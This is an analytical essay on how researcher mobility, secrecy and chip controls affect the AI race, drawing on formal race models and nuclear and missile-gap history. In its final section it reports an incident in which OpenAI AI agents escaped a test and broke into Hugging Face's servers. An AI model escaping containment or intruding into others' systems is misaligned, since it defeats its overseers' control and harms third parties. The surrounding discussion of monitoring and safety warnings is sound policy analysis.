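- If Moonshot's own research ran at half speed, s would fall from 0.7 to 0.35 and the baseline lead would grow from 6 months to 13.
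- If research continued at the old pace and only the releases became rarer, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The lead that users see would grow by about three months.

Losing the chips would therefore add three to seven months to the lead over Moonshot, compared with four months for stopping all movement in the baseline example. The first estimate depends on a forecast by one company, Moonshot, and the second on an invented share for movers. We therefore cannot tell from them which restriction is stronger, but they suggest that chip controls could be at least as important as stopping movement.

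Aschenbrenner gives more weight to secrets, arguing that leaks cancel the effect of chip controls. Aschenbrenner estimates that the controls roughly triple Chinese companies' computing costs. A six-month lead in techniques would be worth a factor of 1.8, so leaking all of it would offset only part of that increase. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that, despite the controls, restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

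Limits on chips can also make a good recruit more valuable to a follower, because know-how matters more below the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues found. But a recruit whose methods work only on a very large computer will be of little use to a follower short of chips.

### What automated research changes

AI agents now do part of the work of AI research, which could make a departing researcher more or less valuable. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents succeeded without help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

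Google DeepMind reported a smaller effect that month, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. For now, both companies still depend on human judgement, so rivals have good reason to hire their researchers.

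If AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people may need to know how a breakthrough works in detail. A company could then protect its secrets by vetting a few dozen people, or by paying them enough to stay, without slowing down thousands of others. But each of the few dozen would know a larger share of the secrets, so losing one to a rival would do more damage.

Automation may also make some tacit knowledge easier to steal without hiring anyone. Researchers have to tell agents what to do, and a company can keep a record of everything the agents tried, including the failures. Knowledge of dead ends, which once existed only in people's heads, would then be in files that a hacker can copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a company's internal AI tools may reveal secrets to employees who are not supposed to see them.

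On the other hand, a researcher who has AI agents may be able to rebuild more of what the old employer had. The British scientists who came home from Los Alamos could reproduce only part of the work of several thousand people. A researcher with capable agents would depend less on former colleagues, but the new employer would have to pay for the computing power. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A follower that is short of chips may not be able to offer its recruits that much computing power.

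Faster experiments also reduce the time that a recruit's knowledge of failures saves, but they may not reduce its effect on the race. In the earlier example, a recruit who could rule out six of ten approaches saved the follower nine months. If agents cut each test from three months to one, the recruit saves only three months. But if the leader also works three times as fast, it makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in nine, so the recruit helps the follower catch up as much as before.

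Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. After an ordinary theft, the leader can rebuild its lead because it still does research faster than the thief. Stealing such a model would also speed up the thief's research, and if it raised s to the level of p, the lead would not recover at all. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies, so a shortage of chips might protect the leader even after its secrets were stolen.

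## How would a longer or more secret lead change the race?

Confining researchers might give a leader a few extra months, but the race becomes safer only if the leader uses them for precautions. A company that is ahead has time to test a model for longer, fix the problems it finds, or wait, but it can also carry on at full speed. Researchers who have modelled this choice reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about luck, hostility and how much rivals know about each other.

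### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

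Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At full hostility (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities. The follower gets nothing if it loses, so it will give up any amount of safety to win. With no precautions, its score equals its whole capability, the highest it can reach. The leader can therefore win only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in capability. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, wins, and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. A less hostile follower has something to lose from a disaster, so the leader can choose more safety and still win. Its safety level is then the lead divided by the level of hostility, e, up to a maximum of 1.

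A longer lead could make disaster much less likely. In this model, a lead of 1 equals the progress a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them saved 12 months, a figure invented for illustration, a fully hostile race would end in disaster half the time with a 6-month lead and 17 percent of the time with a 10-month lead.

Across all possible pairs of teams, the average lead is μ/3, so the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/3 when μ is at most 1. This matches the paper's general formula for n teams, 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). The table compares this case with ones in which the teams know less, using the paper's formulas for two fully hostile teams.

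| Largest possible capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 4 | 0 percent | 8 percent | 23 percent |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues also write that, at full hostility, teams are safer when they know only their own capability than when they also know their rivals'. Their formulas give this result only when μ is above 1.

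Researchers who change jobs affect such a race in two ways. They narrow the lead, which leaves the winner less room for safety, and they reveal how far a rival has got, which can make the race much more dangerous or much safer. Suppose μ is 1 and each team knows only its own capability. A leader at 0.8 then chooses a safety level of 0.4. The leader cuts that level to 0.1 if a recruit reveals that the follower is at 0.7, and raises it to 0.7 if the follower is at 0.1.

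Spin-offs also add teams. When everyone knows everyone's capability and μ is 1, going from two fully hostile teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly found that splitting an industry among more competitors shifts its resources towards speed.

### When luck can decide the winner

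In real races the stronger team sometimes loses, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. If one side's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning when m is 6 and over 99 percent when m is 60.

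If luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning, so both sides take more care. Knowing each other's capabilities then makes the race safer on average. If small advantages are decisive and hostility is high, the same knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In one example, with hostility of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, the switch comes at an m of about 6. The difference can be small, though. For those values without luck, the calculated risk is just under 50 percent whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities.

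A race can become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments knew much more clearly what they had to build, and American scientists were keeping their results secret. If AI develops in the same way, news about rivals may do the most harm late in the race, when everyone knows what to build and a few weeks could decide who wins.

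Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly revealed a narrow lead with Sputnik, and the United States hurried to catch up. Argentina and Brazil could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to race. These cases fit the model but are weak tests of it, because Argentina and Brazil also had other reasons to stay out, such as access to civilian nuclear technology.

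### Close rivals and distant followers

In these models each team's capability is fixed, so nobody can catch up by trying harder. In the 1980s the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled races in which firms see each other's progress and adjust their effort. In those races, rivals try hardest when they are close, and a follower that falls far behind becomes discouraged. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) places this work in a long line of research on firms that try to get ahead first, leapfrog one another or give up. Consistent with this, Aghion and colleagues found that competition raised patenting more in British industries where firms were technologically close.

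A company can also speed up because of a rumour, which a new recruit could easily carry. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing of a possible breakthrough elsewhere. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses this as evidence that AI companies respond to news of each other's progress, though it is only one case.

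If the free movement of researchers keeps rivals close, it may make them work harder and leave them less room for safety. A long lead could calm the race by persuading followers to give up, but governments may be less willing to give up than firms, because a state that fears its rival cannot leave the contest as a company can by moving to another market.

A distant follower may also take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap increases the risk in a model by Stafford's team when hostility is high. A follower that expects to lose a careful race, and hates the idea of losing, has little reason to be careful. This is a serious objection to the idea that a longer lead always makes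 the race safer.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that current models are advanced enough for researchers to learn a lot from them about how AI goes wrong. He therefore thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies use the time for safety research.

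No company's own lead is long enough to provide that year, since leads are usually less than a year over Chinese rivals and often only weeks over American ones. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together, and authoritarian governments to join them eventually.

Even a leader with enough time might not slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each race, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, expressed as a share of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

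Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on λ, the effective rate of disaster if both firms race (a different λ from the one in the lead equation):

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too low to make firms slow down, and both race.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, endless racing by both firms is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not.
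- If λ is between these values, the firms may settle into either pattern, depending on what each expects the other to do.

A lead gives a firm the option of slowing down, but whether it does can depend on what it expects its rival to do. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which λ is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader expects its rival to keep racing whatever happens, racing on is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396, so it races on and gains about 1.5 percent. If it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level, it prefers to slow down.

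A leader with no rival should be more cautious. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, competing firms never stop at a lower level of capability than a monopolist would, and they often go further. This supports the idea that a secure lead allows restraint. But the monopolist cares only about its own profits, so it too may take risks that the public would not accept.

Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder. Suppose two firms have agreed to advance only as fast as safety research, at half their top speed, but each can hide its newest models for six months. A firm that secretly races will be three months ahead before its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, the agreement survives only if this delay in noticing is short enough. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees would shorten the delay, and Anthropic has committed to doing this on its own. Researchers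 who change companies can also shorten it, though a company can't rely on someone leaving its rival at the right moment.

There is little historical evidence that leaders slow down when they discover they are well ahead. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one, and Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but the project continued at full speed because it had other aims by then, including the defeat of Japan. An AI company also has other reasons to keep going when its nearest rival falls behind.

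Attitudes to slowing down were mixed in 2026. After Amodei's essay appeared in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. Later that month, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the White House's terms for AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December, a government task force met executives from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia to set safety deadlines under the accord (*Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, The News International, 2026). Deadlines could prompt a leader to use some of its lead time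 for safety, but a voluntary accord cannot force it to.

### A secure lead and concentrated power

A leader that builds powerful AI safely could still misuse it. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves this out, because in its model the winner's AI either works or causes a disaster. But rivals' hostility depends partly on what they expect the winner to do. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world", and a government that believes this will take large risks to avoid losing.

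Fear of domination can therefore cancel the benefit of a longer lead. In the earlier example, dropping all precautions saved 12 months. With a 6-month lead and hostility of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution. If it extends its lead to 10 months but frightens its rival so much that hostility rises to 1, the chance of disaster goes from zero to 17 percent.

A frightened rival may also attack. Fudenberg and Koh mention two proposals in which the United States and China would enforce an agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. A country that expects to fall permanently behind would have a reason to carry out that threat early.

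Within a country, a secure lead removes some of the outside checks on a company. Customers and staff who distrust the leader need somewhere else to go, and rivals have the skill and motive to find fault with its claims. Limits on leaving weaken these checks further, since a researcher who disagrees with the company can no longer resign and join a competitor. Secrecy can also keep colleagues from learning why someone left. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, he agreed not to tell the other scientists why.

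More competitors would restore some of these checks, but they would probably also make the race faster. Coordinated slowdowns raise a similar worry, because critics say that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. Independent evaluators, courts and legislatures can check a leading company without adding another competitor. They need access to the company's work, so a government that imposes secrecy to protect a lead would also have to decide which outsiders may see that work.

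### The missile gap

Secrecy can make a country overestimate its rival. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" and built missiles quickly to close it.

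By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Satellite photographs and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, helped correct the estimate. But American production continued after officials learned the truth, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. Accurate information might have prevented the panic in 1957, but it did not end the build-up once factories, budgets and plans were in place.

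Secrecy can make a rival seem stronger or weaker than it is, because people who lack information fall back on their assumptions. In the missile gap, Americans overestimated the Soviet arsenal. Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had and encouraged the mistake because they hoped it would make the United States back down, so the episode does not show that secrecy makes both sides overestimate each other. Before Sputnik, American officials underestimated Soviet progress and did not hurry their own satellite. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without starting a regional race.

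If officials do overestimate a rival, the results could be worse with AI than with missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse. Precautions can add to the fear because, as *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* puts it, "reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression". If a government suddenly confined its AI researchers only to stop leaks, a rival could conclude that the government was close to a breakthrough.

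AI companies reveal more than Soviet missile factories did, because anyone can test a model once it is on the market. The danger of a similar mistake is greatest for models that a company uses only internally. Staff who move between companies or talk to colleagues elsewhere are one of the few sources of information about these models, and what they reveal could calm a rival or alarm it.

### Safety methods and warnings

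Researchers who change jobs also take safety methods with them, such as ways to test or monitor a model. A leader has good reason to want followers to have these methods, because a follower's accident could harm everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to cases in which the loser's experiments are dangerous too. At full hostility, when nobody knows any capabilities, each side invests half as much in safety when both sides' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count. This is because each side bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

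A ban on joining competitors blocks the spread of safety methods as well as other knowledge, unless companies publish those methods or share them deliberately. Sharing could also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. When the prize for winning is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large, so a leader could extend its lead too far for the pact to work.

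Warnings are harder to share safely, because they also reveal progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. Software makers needed to know so they could fix the weaknesses, but competitors also learned from the announcement what Anthropic had built. In Ding's model, a competitor that hears such a warning may speed up even though it believes the danger is real, so companies with the most valuable leads stay silent most often. If a company warns others only to prevent an accident that would harm it too, its warnings still reduce the overall risk, because it gives them only when the benefit outweighs the danger of a faster race.

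Ding also finds that a confidential channel can make competitors less likely to speed up after a public warning. Safety staff at different companies can provide such a channel by talking to one another or to outside evaluators, but their employers may see these conversations as leaks.

In October 2026 OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers publicly disagreed about where that line is. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

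The three dispute this. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

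OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. The details matter because a description of how a monitoring system failed could help another company prevent the same failure but also reveal how OpenAI builds its agents. The researchers fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, the dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI's account is correct. Clear written rules on what safety staff may tell a named evaluator would make such disputes less likely, but would not settle what a researcher may tell a competitor about a danger both companies face.
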